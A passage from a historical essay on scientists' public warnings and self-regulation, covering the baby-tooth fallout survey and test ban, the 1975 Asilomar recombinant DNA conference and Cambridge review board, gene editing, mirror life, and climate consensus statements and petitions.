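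Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. Among children born in the early 1950s, the strontium-90 in their teeth rose with year of birth, as nuclear testing increased. In later batches, children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as those born in 1950.

Parents could see where their children's teeth went and read how the laboratory measured them, but they could not repeat the measurements themselves. Other laboratories could, and government surveys of milk supported the findings. People could accept the numbers without trusting Commoner's politics, and the argument had moved on to what the numbers meant. Officials could truthfully answer that the levels were below the recommended limits. The tooth survey measured exposure, not illness. It showed that fallout was in the children of St Louis, which was enough to alarm many parents, but estimates of how many cancers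 it would cause still depended on the disputed reasoning about small doses.

The teeth remained useful to researchers after the dispute ended, which is unlikely to be true of a list of signatures. In 2001 staff at Washington University found some 85,000 of the teeth in storage, and researchers have since used them to study the donors' health.

### Credit for the test ban

Public opinion had turned against testing before the baby-tooth survey produced any results. In April 1957, a month before Pauling wrote his appeal, a Gallup poll found that 63 per cent of Americans favoured stopping hydrogen-bomb tests if every other country did the same. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the next 16 months saw some of the heaviest testing of the Cold War. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* describes the 1963 test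 ban treaty as "hastily arranged" after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which seems right about the timing. Fear of imminent war produced a treaty within ten months, after five years of petitions had failed to do so.

The treaty, which the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Its terms closely match the complaint of Pauling and the tooth collectors. It stopped the fallout but did not limit the weapons themselves, and the US conducted more tests after 1963, all underground, than it had before. The match does not prove that the campaigners influenced the treaty, because the tests that produced fallout were also those that each side could detect without inspectors. Any treaty that avoided the dispute over inspections would have had the same terms.

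The fallout warnings more plausibly influenced how Kennedy presented the treaty to the public. In his televised address of 26 July 1963 he spoke of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". The numbers might look small beside natural hazards, he said, but "this is not a natural health hazard, and it is not a statistical issue". Pauling had taken the same side in his argument with Teller. Teller told the Senate that ratifying the treaty would give away the country's future safety. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, with 25 of the 33 Republicans in favour.

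The missile crisis probably explains most of the treaty's timing, and the problem of inspection most of its terms. The fallout campaign made atmospheric testing unpopular enough that a president could present a ban as protection for children. The tooth survey deserves only a modest share of the credit for that campaign's effect. Its first published results covered births up to the mid-1950s, and the fiftyfold rise, the figure people now quote most often, came from the teeth of children who were still infants when Kennedy spoke.

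Trust in Pauling, who had campaigned for the test ban, was more divided by party than support for the ban itself. On 10 October 1963, the day the treaty came into force, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that he had won the Peace Prize for 1962. *Life* magazine criticized the award in an editorial titled "A Weird Insult from Norway".

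## The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, 1975

In the early 1970s a group of American biologists warned about experiments that they and their colleagues were planning with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have cut from one organism and joined to DNA from another. Russell and Pauling had asked governments to give something up, but the biologists began by pausing their own experiments. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants in a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, agreed on rules for starting again. Scientists in other fields have treated the conference as a model ever since, and AI researchers met at the same site in 2017 to draw up the Asilomar AI Principles.

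### The experiment Berg put off

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, described the plan at a summer course on Long Island. Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, telephoned Berg to object. The hybrid might grow in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so an accident could let a tumour virus's genes spread from person to person. Berg consulted other colleagues, and that autumn he postponed the part of the experiment that used *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson, an insider who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 1975, describes these events in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

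Some people had already received SV40 by accident, because manufacturers grew early polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells and some batches contained the virus. In January 1973 about a hundred scientists reviewed the evidence at an earlier meeting at Asilomar. They found no sign that the vaccine had changed cancer rates, and no proof that any known virus caused cancer in people. Some of them worried more about the effects of precautions. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and slow the search for a cure. He thought that five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives a cure would save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, disagreed with him about the ethics rather than the facts about viruses, answering that the dead might have had nothing to do with the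 research.

### A letter asking everyone to stop

At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an experiment he had just done with Stanley Cohen. They had used an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which will join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. With it they had combined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Two researchers asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the dangers. The next morning, those still at the conference discussed them for about half an hour and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973) told the Academy's president that some of the new hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public", and asked for a study committee. *Science*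 published the letter that September.

The Academy put Berg in charge. By then he had learned that his private restraint was not enough. Some of the scientists writing to ask for plasmids were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and in July they published their conclusions with four more signatories, including Boyer and Cohen.

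*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to join its eleven signers in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signers advised caution, but not a pause, for experiments with other animal DNA. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research. Russell's manifesto had included no similar admission about its evidence.

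Many scientists protested, but the moratorium held. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed", but nobody was inspecting laboratories, so we know only that no breach came to light. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, mailed hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments he had already begun and arguing for tighter limits than Berg's.

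### Who was in the room

The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, others chosen by the session chairmen, and experts on the hazards. Berg settled the final list. Reporters could attend if they filed no stories until the conference ended, and the organisers proposed that the Academy keep the tapes and let nobody copy them. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* suggests that the organisers may have admitted reporters because, soon after Watergate, they feared accusations of a cover-up.

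A few lawyers came, but the list of participants includes no elected official, environmental group or trade union. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended, regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view". Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had grown out of the protests against the Vietnam War, was not represented. Its Boston members sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the public had to take part. Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, was one of the signers. Someone handed out copies on the third morning, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

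Not all the guests were experts, even on the technical question. Molecular biologists used bacteria every day, but many had only rudimentary training in handling germs that cause disease. When one panel presented its safety proposals, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of its members had experience with organisms that could cause one. The members sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little. In Ballantyne's terms, specialists in genes were trespassing on a question about infection, and the people who could correct them were a minority at the conference.

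### Matching containment to hazard

The conference's main idea was that safeguards should match the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out four levels of containment: minimal, low, moderate and high. Physical containment meant using equipment and rooms to keep organisms in. Biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner championed at the meeting, meant weakening the bacteria and plasmids so that any that escaped would die out.

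If a laboratory cut up all the DNA of a monkey, inserted the pieces at random into plasmids and grew them in *E. coli*, nobody would know in advance what any one piece did. The participants reasoned that the DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so they assigned the experiment to moderate containment. Staff would have to wear gloves, transfer material inside safety cabinets, put filters on their vacuum lines and work in a restricted room kept at low air pressure so that air leaked inwards. They would also have to use bacteria and plasmids that were much less able to multiply outside the laboratory. Once they had fully worked out what a piece of DNA contained, they could grow it with ordinary plasmids, and later, as safer plasmids became available, in a low-risk laboratory.

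The same experiment with frog DNA needed only low containment, which mainly added safety cabinets for work that might create a spray and a ban on pipetting by mouth to normal good practice. The conference ruled out cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

The two kinds of barrier reinforce each other. With invented numbers, if one bacterium in a million got out of the room and one escaped bacterium in a hundred million survived outside, the chance of a given bacterium doing both would be one in a hundred trillion, if the two failures were independent. The weak point is the initial estimate of hazard, which the organisers conceded would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Science for the People later objected that nobody had measured whether DNA from "higher" organisms was more dangerous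 than DNA from "lower" ones. If the ranking was wrong, the experiments with almost no physical containment might be the most dangerous. Anyone could make that criticism without doubting the biologists' motives, because they had published their reasoning.

### The last morning

On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. One of them, Roger Dworkin, described how injured workers might sue and mentioned that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. The organising committee stayed up drafting a statement and gave it to the participants the next morning, with a deadline of noon.

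Brenner forced an early vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and nearly everyone agreed that it should. Arguments over details went on past the lunch bell, and Berg then called for a vote on the whole provisional text. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The size of the majority is little guide to how many of them had thought the containment levels through, since the document was less than a day old and still changing.

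The new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full NIH guidelines came out on 23 June 1976. They renamed the physical levels P1 to P4, also graded the weakened bacteria, and were often stricter than the Asilomar statement. They required the monkey experiment to be done either in a P4 laboratory or in a P3 laboratory with bacteria that had passed further safety tests. A typical weakened strain had to be so frail that no more than about one cell in a hundred million could pass on the cloned DNA outside the laboratory. The guidelines did not bind private companies.

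### Good faith and the right to decide

The biologists had authority because they had put their own work at risk. In a field where credit goes to whoever publishes first, they had stopped research that their rivals might have continued. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the scientists had won the public's trust because the people who raised the alarm were those with the most reason to want to be left alone. Harold Green, a lawyer who spoke at Asilomar, praised them highly for the pause and called it a moral precedent.

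The scientists' decision to stop some of their experiments was good evidence that they were sincere, though the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. The pause lasted only seven months. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Neither step broke the moratorium, but they showed that its signers could gain from the technique. Unlike the biologists, who could resume their experiments when the pause ended, AI researchers who later gave up shares in their companies could not recover their loss by waiting.

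The pause does little to support the scientists' claim to self-government. Stopping a risky activity shows concern for others, but it does not mean the same person should decide when it is safe to start again or what risk other people should bear. The Asilomar discussions mixed the two claims. David Baltimore opened the conference by reminding participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to, but Green had told them that the government would make the policy in the end.

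Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, held a hearing on the subject that April. In a speech at Harvard the next month, he called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate. Scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, he said, although the issues went well beyond their technical competence. "They were making public policy," he said. "And they were making it in private." Calling it private was a little unfair, since many reporters had attended the meeting, but his main point was hard to answer. Kennedy accepted the biologists' good faith but denied that it gave them the authority they had used. Nothing they had given up could meet that objection, because only a process that included the public could have given them that authority.

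### The Cambridge review board

Members of the public soon took part in the decision in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there for recombinant DNA work, and some of its biologists opposed it. The biologist Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building could become infected. On 8 June 1976 a local weekly, the *Boston Phoenix*, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. A secretary showed the article to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for a car park.

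Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. According to the transcript, published by MIT as *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, himself included, did not understand their abbreviations. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how, when a Harvard biochemist offered assurances, Vellucci recalled waking as a boy to find the Charles River full of dead fish and pointed out that the city's sewers overflowed into it. Watson and Berg both wrote to him, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, apparently without effect. At a second hearing in July, the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work (Science for the People, *Current Opinion*, 1976), which it later extended by three months.

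The council also asked for a review board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members. He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral ones. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the issue had arisen from a dispute among scientists and it would be hard to find any without a fixed view. He mentioned the problem of "scientists who have a self interest in experimentation controlling the experimentation" as well. So he looked for residents from different parts of the city. They included a nurse, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a community activist and two former city councillors. One of the former councillors, the businessman Daniel Hayes,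 had also been mayor and became chairman. The board also included Sheldon Krimsky, an academic who studied science policy and sympathised with Science for the People.

The board's members read the NIH guidelines and material from both sides, then questioned experts for and against the research. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours. Scheffler describes the board as a kind of citizens' court that wanted proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt.

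In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. The most important required all P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of *E. coli*. Hayes said this would add a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who favoured the research, thought it strict enough for P4 work. But Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that Meselson and the biologist George Wald, a leading opponent, both praised how the board had done its job. In February the council passed nearly all the recommendations unanimously, with Vellucci voting in favour. Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH rules to every laboratory in the city, with or without federal money. The city also banned P4 work, required safety training and, according to the National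 Library of Medicine, put laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research. Science for the People had surveyed technicians at MIT the previous spring and found many worried about poor training.

The board's members had heard both sides at length, owed nothing to either, and came out close to the position of the experts at Asilomar. Their agreement is much better evidence for the Asilomar rules than the show of hands in the chapel. The ordinance also made work harder for researchers. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that it prohibited work the NIH allowed, and Harvard's biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. Other citizens' panels might not do as well, since this was one board in a city full of universities, and a moratorium gave the scientists a strong reason to cooperate.

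In 1981 Genetics Institute, a company that the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne had co-founded, wanted a laboratory in neighboring Somerville, which had held no inquiry like Cambridge's. Ptashne said he would be willing to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and one alderman asked how people in Somerville should feel if the work had frightened scientists five years earlier. The company gave up on the site and by 1982 had settled in Cambridge. Another company, Biogen, had already chosen Cambridge despite its stricter rules, partly because, as an executive put it, the battle there had been fought. Both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the prospect of jobs and taxes helped to win Vellucci over. Still, Ptashne's personal assurance failed in Somerville, where there was no local procedure to support it.

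Members of Congress introduced some 16 bills to regulate the research, but none passed. *Pathogen Security* credits the scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first. Kennedy could have criticized them for the same thing. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports on a play based on the hearings, *No Recombination Without Representation*, which was staged in the room where they took place.

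### What the question left out

Berg defended the caution of 1975 for the rest of his life. In 2007 he said that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that being cautious was sensible because they had no data. In 2015 he said that most of the committee had privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, though "nobody could say zero risk". The second remark supports his account of their caution, but a reader of the 1974 letter would not have guessed that most of its signers were warning of a disaster they thought so unlikely.

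The more serious criticism concerns what the scientists chose to discuss. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy at Harvard, the historian of biology J. Benjamin Hurlbut and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha argued that the Asilomar participants had reduced the public's many concerns about genetic engineering to accidental escape from the laboratory, the hazard that biologists were best placed to manage. The participants did not discuss the deliberate release of altered organisms, their use as weapons or the ethics of altering people. Because the experts defined the risk, they could decide what the public was entitled to worry about, and when. The historical study *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes the same narrowing on both sides of the Atlantic, as debate moved from the ethics of engineering human beings in the 1960s to laboratory safety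 and regulation in the 1970s.

Berg answered that the organisers had left these subjects out on purpose, because they had only a few days and the applications were still remote. That justifies the agenda of one meeting, but it does not explain why no other meeting with comparable authority took up the rest. Biotechnology companies were planting altered crops in open fields long before the public had settled what it thought of them. The Cambridge board complicates the critics' case, because its members were laypeople and they too set the "philosophical issues" aside as beyond their task. The city had asked them about public health, which suggests that whoever frames the question limits the discussion, whether or not the people answering it are scientists.

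A harsher critique, *Scientific slop* (2026), calls Asilomar a rhetorical success but a substantive failure, because competitive pressure led to most restrictions being abandoned within a decade. Competition surely played a part, but the NIH did not substantively relax the rules until the end of 1978, after a 1977 meeting concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. The organisers had said from the start that they would lower the standards if the risks turned out to be smaller. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it and campaigned against regulation without waiting for such evidence, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* relates.

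### Genome editing and He Jiankui

Forty years later Berg and Baltimore tried the method again. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, had made it far easier to alter human embryos, and the changes would pass to later generations. In January 2015 they joined a small meeting in Napa, California, and that spring they and 16 co-authors published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged anyone from using edited embryos to produce a child. *Trust in Science* points out that the sequence closely followed that of the 1970s, from informal talks to a published appeal to a larger conference. *Governing with public engagement* notes that Berg and Baltimore invoked Asilomar partly to present its history as one of scientists taking responsibility. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to produce children from edited embryos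 until the safety questions had been resolved and there was broad consensus in society.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Several American scientists had known of his plans or his results and had not warned the public. Baltimore, who was chairing a second summit in Hong Kong that week, called the case "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

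The 1974 pause had depended on a few dozen laboratories whose leaders knew one another and mostly relied on the same funders. By 2018 the tools were cheap and spread across many countries, and anyone who ignored the appeal could hope to be first. The appeal still gave other scientists a public standard by which to condemn He Jiankui, but it took a state to punish him. In March 2019 Berg and 17 others asked governments to adopt a fixed-length moratorium on making gene-edited children, after which each country would have to consult its public before permitting any. This would have given the decision to the kind of body that Kennedy had wanted to make it.

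### Mirror life

The closest recent parallel to the Berg letter appeared in *Science* in December 2024, when 38 researchers from nine countries warned against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules. A bacterium built entirely from them might grow normally, but most natural defences against bacteria depend on the shape of molecules. Immune cells might fail to recognise it, enzymes might be unable to digest it, and the viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it. The researchers feared that it could spread unchecked and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

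Some of the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had been working towards making one. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had hoped to build a mirror cell and dropped the project. The group estimated that the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. This made the work easier to give up than Berg's experiment, since no rival was about to publish, and it meant that the warning came before companies or governments had invested much. The group wrote that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be dangerous, and asked funders not to support the work. They published a technical report of about 300 pages so that ecologists and immunologists could look for mistakes. They called for a wider discussion among scientists, governments and the public, and did not offer to write the rules themselves.

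Part of that discussion took place at Asilomar in February 2025, when about 300 people marked the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The anniversary meeting covered much of what the first one had excluded, including biological weapons and the release of altered organisms. It also covered AI and mirror life. Meetings on mirror life followed at the Pasteur Institute in Paris that June and in Manchester in September, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror organisms.

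There was much less agreement about how far research should go short of making a whole mirror bacterium. Mirror-image proteins resist digestion, which makes them attractive as drugs, and the December paper supported continued research on them. The hard case is a mirror ribosome, which would assemble such proteins in quantity. Ting Zhu's laboratory in Hangzhou had already used a mirror enzyme to copy the RNA from which one could be built. A working mirror ribosome would give drug chemists a better way to make these proteins, but it would also be one of the most difficult parts of a mirror cell to make.

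## Statements of scientific consensus on climate change

Climate scientists could not point to experiments they had postponed, as the biologists at Asilomar could, and since the late 1980s they have relied mainly on agreement and procedure to support their warnings. They have used three kinds of statement, which journalists and campaigners often confuse. An assessment is a report in which a body with published rules reviews the research. A measured consensus is a count of the papers or scientists that accept a proposition, such as the well-known figure of 97 per cent. A signed warning is a text signed by scientists, sometimes thousands of them.

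### How the IPCC approves a report

Two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are governments, but unpaid scientists write its reports from published research. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau that the governments elect picks the team for each chapter. Under IPCC rules (IPCC, 2013), the bureau should aim for a range of scientific views in each team and include members from developing countries and some who have never worked on an IPCC report.

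Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, they nominate themselves and the IPCC accepts those with relevant expertise, so a qualified sceptic can join. The second draft goes to governments as well as experts. Review editors, who cannot be authors of the chapter they oversee, check that the authors take every comment into account. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

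Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers of each IPCC report line by line, with authors present to check that it still matches the science. They only "accept" the chapters, and the cover must state that they have not approved the contents in detail. Outsiders can therefore compare the summary with the chapters to see what the delegates cut. In April 2014 delegates removed graphs of emissions by countries' income from the summary of a report on reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they had also deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. The deleted material remained in the chapters.

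Line-by-line approval by governments makes the IPCC's summaries cautious but harder to dismiss. In 2021 delegates from Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters accepted the statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. In Goldman's terms, an endorsement is stronger evidence when the endorser would have preferred to refuse it. The International AI Safety Report borrowed parts of this model, but its experts kept control of the text.

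The first major attack on the procedure came in 1996. Delegates in Madrid had agreed in November 1995 that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, then revised it in response to comments and to match the summary. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. The IPCC answered that its rules had required the changes. Most readers could understand an accusation that someone had altered the chapter after the meeting, even though they could not judge its science. The 2013 rules allow only editorial changes and those needed for consistency with the summary, and authors must list the consistency changes in writing.

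The procedure also let through a mistake in the 2007 report, where authors wrote that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a date they took from a campaign group's report. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the authors left the date in. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, asked the world's science academies to review its methods, and then adopted a protocol for handling mistakes. Because the IPCC had published the reviewers' comments, critics could see where the review had failed.

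### Where the 97 per cent comes from

An assessment doesn't show how many scientists share its conclusion. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes investigated whether such reports were hiding dissent by reading the abstracts of 928 scientific papers published from 1993 to 2003. She classed 75 per cent as accepting that humans were warming the climate and 25 per cent as taking no position. None rejected that view.

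John Cook and colleagues published a much larger count in 2013, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They searched a database for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944 abstracts after removing irrelevant ones. Twenty-four volunteers from a website that rebuts climate sceptics rated the abstracts without seeing the authors or journals. Two people rated each abstract, and a third settled any dispute they could not resolve.

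The raters put 3,896 abstracts in the categories that endorse human-caused warming, 78 in those that reject it, and 40 in an uncertain category. The other 7,930 took no position. The headline figure leaves those out:

3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 3,896 / 4,014 = 97.1 per cent

Critics objected that the calculation left out two-thirds of the abstracts and that "endorse" covered three different things. An abstract could state that humans were the main cause of recent warming, state that humans were warming the climate without saying how much, or only imply it, for instance by recommending that farmers store carbon in soil to limit climate change. A reader's breakdown published on the economics blog Econlib put only 64 abstracts in the first category. The share of agreement depends on which abstracts are counted as endorsements and which are included in the total.

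| Abstracts counted as agreeing | Abstracts counted in total | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3,896 that endorse, openly or by implication | 4,014 that take a position or express uncertainty | 97.1% |
| 986 that endorse openly | 1,010 that openly endorse or reject | 97.6% |
| 64 that call humans the main cause | 73 that put the human share above or below half | 87.7% |
| 3,896 that endorse, openly or by implication | All 11,944 | 32.6% |
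| 64 that call humans the main cause | All 11,944 | 0.5% |

David Legates and colleagues went lower still. They accepted only 41 of the 64, which gives 0.3 per cent.

The last two rows mistakenly treat silence as disagreement. Astronomers do not state in each paper that the Earth goes round the sun. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own papers in full. Among the 2,142 papers rated this way, the share with no position fell from about 62 per cent when judged by abstract to 36 per cent when judged by the full paper, and 97.2 per cent of those taking a position endorsed human-caused warming. Only 14 per cent of the authors they wrote to replied, so this check is useful but not decisive. The complaint in the third row is fairer. The claim that 97 per cent of papers call humans the main cause leaves out that most of the abstracts counted did not explicitly address how large the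 human share was.

The economist Richard Tol made the most detailed criticisms in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014). He objected that many of the abstracts were about the effects of climate change or about policy, and that a specialist in carbon taxes provides no evidence on what is heating the planet. Among papers on methods and past climates, he put agreement at about 93 per cent. He called the 97 per cent a vote of confidence by climate researchers in the smaller group who study causes. This is Goldman's point about disciples, and it seems right, because a thousand papers on crops that take the cause of warming for granted add little to the physical evidence, though they are a good guide to what scientists believe.

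Tol's own estimate of the consensus was 91 per cent. He calculated that 6.7 per cent of the final ratings were still wrong, and assumed that correcting them would move abstracts towards rejection at the same rate as earlier corrections had. Cook and colleagues answered, in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014), that this assumption added about 300 nonexistent papers rejecting human-caused warming. Their argument was stronger than his, since the raters had found only 78 such papers and Tol's calculation did not identify the rest. Tol's complaint that Cook had withheld data on who rated what and when was better founded. Withholding the data gave people who already thought climate researchers secretive another reason to think so. Yet Tol wrote that he had "no doubt" that the literature overwhelmingly supported human-caused climate change.

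A later count avoided some of these problems. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, searched more broadly and found 88,125 papers published since 2012. They drew 3,000 at random, discarded 282 that were not about climate science, and found four sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718. The consensus is 99.85 per cent if papers that took no position count as accepting human-caused warming, and 99.53 per cent if they are left out, as Cook had done. They also trained a program to look for words common in sceptical papers, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and found 28 sceptical papers among the thousand it ranked highest. The percentage changes little whether or not papers with no position are counted, but it still covers only the cause of the warming.

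The day after Cook's paper appeared, a message on President Obama's Twitter account said that 97 per cent of scientists agreed that climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous", although nobody had rated the abstracts for danger. The message used a finding of fact to support a judgement about risk, as the twelve geneticists did in the mosquito example.

### Petitions and signatures

A signed warning usually includes judgements and policy proposals as well as facts. Cottey (2022), in *Climate and nature emergency*, traces the modern form to the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, a leaflet that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, issued in 1992. About 1,700 scientists signed it, including most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences. They warned that humanity and nature were on a "collision course", and asked people to accept limits on consumption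 and population. The leaflet was largely forgotten until 2017, when the ecologist William Ripple and colleagues published a "second notice" in *BioScience* with more than 15,000 signatories. The notice graphed nine trends since 1960, and all had got worse except the one for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Opponents of climate policy had already shown how easily they could produce such a list. In 1998 Arthur Robinson, a chemist who ran a small private institute in Oregon, mailed American scientists a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set limits on greenhouse gases. The signatories declared that no convincing evidence showed these gases would cause catastrophic heating. Seitz wrote the covering letter, and the package included an article in the typeface and layout of the National Academy's own journal. The Academy said it had nothing to do with the petition and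 that its journal had not published the article. Robinson eventually claimed more than 31,000 signatures.

Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign the Oregon Petition. About 9,000 of the signers had doctorates, and by the organisers' own count 39 had trained in climatology. Pranksters had added a Spice Girl's name to an early version. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of the signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field and identified 26. Eleven of them said they still agreed with the petition, and only one of those 11 was an active climate researcher. The wording also made the petition easier to sign, because someone who accepted that humans were causing most of the warming could still doubt that it would be catastrophic. Even genuine signatures therefore did not contradict the 97 per cent consensus.

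In November 2019 Ripple and colleagues published a third warning, this time of a "climate emergency", with 11,258 signatories from 153 countries. Reporters soon found Mickey Mouse and Albus Dumbledore, from the Harry Potter novels, on the list, and the organisers removed 34 names, about 0.3 per cent. The false names did not affect any of the graphs, but several news reports were about Dumbledore, and critics could discuss the list instead of the climate. Few of the real signers were climate scientists. The warning called for changes in diet, a stable or shrinking population and an economy less devoted to growth, questions on which a marine biologist has about as much authority as any other citizen.

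Some sympathetic scientists refused to sign. Cottey describes one group that found the 2017 notice too top-down in tone and complained that it contained almost nothing about poor people. Others argued that too much data numbs readers. Cottey replies that scientists should write accurate warnings for people who are willing to read them, and leave journalists, politicians and others to reach everyone else. He adds that none of the warnings has proved a false alarm. That is difficult to test, since the signers of 1992 gave humanity "one or a few decades" to avert the threats they described, and admirers and critics could judge that in opposite ways.

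### The hacked emails

In November 2009, weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which maintained one of the main records of world temperature. Some of the scientists' private remarks looked bad. Phil Jones, the unit's director, had written in 1999 of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from certain tree rings, which had stopped tracking thermometer readings after about 1960. Jones had replaced the later tree-ring data in a graph with thermometer readings without making this clear. In 2004 he had written that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if they had to redefine peer review.

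A British parliamentary committee, two university-appointed panels and several American bodies investigated. The fullest inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty but concluded that they had consistently failed to be open. It also found the graph misleading. Jones had wanted to exclude two papers from the IPCC's 2007 report, but the IPCC's procedure worked and the report discussed both.

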